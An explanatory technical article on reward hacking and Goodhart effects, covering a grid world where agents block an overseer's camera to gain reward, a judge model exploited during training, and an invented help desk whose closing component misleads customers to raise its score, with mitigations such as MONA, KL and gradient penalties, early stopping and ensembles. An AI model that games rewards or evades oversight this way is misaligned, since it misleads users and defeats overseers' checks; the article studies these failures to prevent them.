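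An overseer may judge badly. The team studied this in a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box falling in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect another reward. Agents that optimized further ahead were more likely to learn to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, agents that optimized only one step ahead often failed at the task, and a moderate horizon worked best. Lindner put the workable range at roughly 5 to 15 steps. He called random noise a fairly benign test, and a human overseer's mistakes are likely to be more systematic.

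Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal approval in this grid world with approval from trained classifiers:

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they aren't an independent replication. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero is weak evidence of safety. More realistic tests matter more, but Lindner said in June 2025 that the team had hoped to produce them and had not managed to.

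### KL budgets

The usual way to limit optimization strength is to subtract a penalty from the reward, L − β × KL, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. This mainly addresses the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since a reward model is more reliable on outputs like those it learned from. With p₀ as the starting model, the best policy under the penalty is

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(L(y)/β) / Z

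where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with image generators, derives a limitation from this formula. Suppose two outputs start out equally likely, and L rates the worse one higher by 1. With β = 1, the worse output becomes 2.7 times as likely as the better one. With β = 4, it becomes 1.3 times as likely. A stronger penalty shrinks the mistake but never reverses it, and it shrinks the model's correct preferences too. *GARDO* therefore proposes applying the penalty selectively, since the proxy is reliable for many outputs.

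Experiments confirm both the benefit and the cost. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small models on school arithmetic. The reward came either from a fixed rule or from a language model that judged each solution with the correct answer in front of it. The table gives accuracy on new problems:

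| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger model learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. Adding the penalty prevented most of that damage. The fixed rule left much less to exploit, and the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by almost eight points.

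The gradient penalty subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change to the model would lose much of the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on such peaks. In their larger mathematics experiments, the penalty lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers. The penalty could fail where a proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region, such as when a judge scores every long answer highly. The results for the larger model come from single runs.

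A KL budget that suits one model may not suit another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from their starting points without immediate collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely at similar KL distances. Those runs measured KL without penalizing it, so they can inform the choice of budget but don't test whether the penalty works.

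Heavy-tailed errors call for a different measure of distance. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), earlier work by Huang and colleagues proved guarantees for a χ² penalty that a KL penalty can't provide. The χ² divergence is the average, over the starting model's outputs, of (p/p₀ − 1)². In the earlier example, where a shift of only 0.15 nats made one-in-a-billion errors appear in 1% of outputs, χ² would be about 100,000. The rise in the average error also can't exceed

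(standard deviation of the error) × √χ²

so keeping χ² below 0.25 limits the rise to half a standard deviation, if that standard deviation is finite. The price is high, because merely picking the better of two outputs has a χ² of 0.33.

Developers who optimize prompts sometimes limit the number of edits instead. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that this limits changes to the text but not to the behavior, because one added sentence can change every output. A hard limit may work better than any distance penalty when the developer knows the exploit. For example, the power company's agent could not have edited its simulator without write access.

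### Early stopping

A developer can save checkpoints during training, score each one on a held-out measure of V and keep the best, instead of fixing a budget in advance. This works against any Goodhart effect that the held-out measure can detect. The developer has to repeat the measurement for each checkpoint, which takes a lot of work when V requires human judges.

Watching L is no substitute. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the judge's score kept climbing after accuracy had peaked.

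*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) followed the procedure with agents that look for ways to gain administrator rights on Linux computers. Training ran for 1,000 steps, with 100 held-out trials every 100 steps. Under all four rewards tested, held-out success eventually fell while training success stayed high. The paper attributes this mainly to overfitting to the training scenarios, which more varied scenarios might fix. But one part looks like a Goodhart effect, because a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds lowered held-out success at the end of training by eight points.

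The developer also has to retest the chosen checkpoint on fresh trials. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 88% and each was tested on 100 trials, the highest score would average about 93% by luck alone.

### Combining and repairing reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on different data or from different starting points. Averaging their scores reduces random error, which reduces the regressional effect. A more conservative rule uses the lowest score. Suppose three models give one answer 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and another 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The second answer has the higher average, but the conservative rule selects the first because its lowest score is higher. This rule protects against an exploit that inflates the scores from only some of the models, but it also rejects good answers that one model scores too low.

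The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If each has an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With five models, that is 0.20 if the errors are independent and 0.84 if ρ is 0.8. Models trained on the same human ratings probably share many errors, such as overrating length, and neither rule removes shared errors. *Goodhart in the Planner* lists ensembles among the methods that reduce over-optimization. The translation experiments are also encouraging, since human raters preferred outputs chosen by a combination of metrics. However, those metrics differed more in design than the members of a typical ensemble do.

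More human labels can correct shared errors if they cover the outputs where those errors occur. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of true labels to repair a proxy before optimizing it, and how the choice of outputs to label affects the remaining regret. A random sample is often a poor choice. If one output in a thousand exploits a fault, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no such outputs, although training may soon make them common. It is better to also label outputs that the proxy scores unusually high, and to collect new labels as the model changes.

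### Choosing a method

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends combining limits on drift with a better reward, since weaker optimization doesn't repair a bad objective and a repaired objective can still fail under extreme optimization. Which combination makes sense depends on three measurements:

- Component mismatch is the amount of final score that a component target gives up in the ranking test.
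- Trust in L comes from plotting V against L as selection gets stronger, and noting where V stops rising.
- Optimization strength is how far the planned training is likely to raise L, which is easier to compare between methods than KL.

| Component mismatch | Final objective | Optimization strength | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Any | Any | Separate training |
| Large | V rises with L throughout the tested range | Within that range | End-to-end training, or Optimas if the components need different training methods |
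| Large | V rises with L up to a point | Stays below that point | Partly joint training with a KL or gradient penalty, stopped early on V |
| Large | V rises with L up to a point | Would pass that point | Label high-scoring outputs, repair L and test again |
| Large | A component can influence how L scores later work | Any | Approval for that component, L for the others |
| Large | V doesn't rise with L | Any | Separate training with better component targets until L is fixed |

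A developer can apply different rows to different components. In every case, the developer should keep any target that covers something L omits, as the mapping target did with road edges.

### An invented help desk

Suppose a software company's help desk has three components. One finds help articles, one writes the reply, and one decides when to close the ticket and writes the closing message. The final objective L is a reward model's estimate of the chance that the customer won't reopen the ticket within two days. The goal V is that the problem is fixed, which staff measure by calling customers a week later.

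The developers first run the ranking test on 300 tickets, with five outputs per component. After correcting for luck, using the search component's relevance target lowers L by 9 points. Using the writing target lowers it by 1 point, which is within the noise.

Next they test L. For each ticket they generate n complete responses, send the one with the highest L, and measure V on 1,000 tickets for each value of n:

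| Responses per ticket | L | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 58% |
| 4 | 67% | 63% |
| 16 | 72% | 66% |
| 64 | 76% | 60% |

At 16 responses, L has gained 11 points and V has gained 8, so the proxy gap is 3 points and the system is still improving. At 64, the proxy gap is 13 points and V has fallen 6 points from its peak. The staff read the selected responses and find that the closing component is influencing the measurement through many messages that wrongly tell customers they can't reopen a ticket.

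End-to-end training of all three components would reinforce those messages, and so would Optimas, because they really do raise L. The developers instead make a separate choice for each component:

- They train the search component on a reward learned from L, since its old target was costing the most.
- They leave the writing component on its existing target.
- They train the closing component only on approval from technicians, who read the conversation and the proposed message without knowing whether the customer later reopened the ticket.

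They also label 500 of the highest-scoring responses and retrain the reward model before training starts. Because retraining changes the scale of L, they repeat the selection test instead of relying on the old peak at 72%. During training they save eight checkpoints and measure V for each on 1,000 new tickets.

Suppose the best checkpoint has a V of 67%, compared with 58% for the original system. Choosing the best of eight equally good checkpoints would add about 2 points by luck, so most of the 9-point gain is probably real. The company should decide whether to switch using an estimate from a final sample of fresh tickets, with some customers still assigned to the old system.
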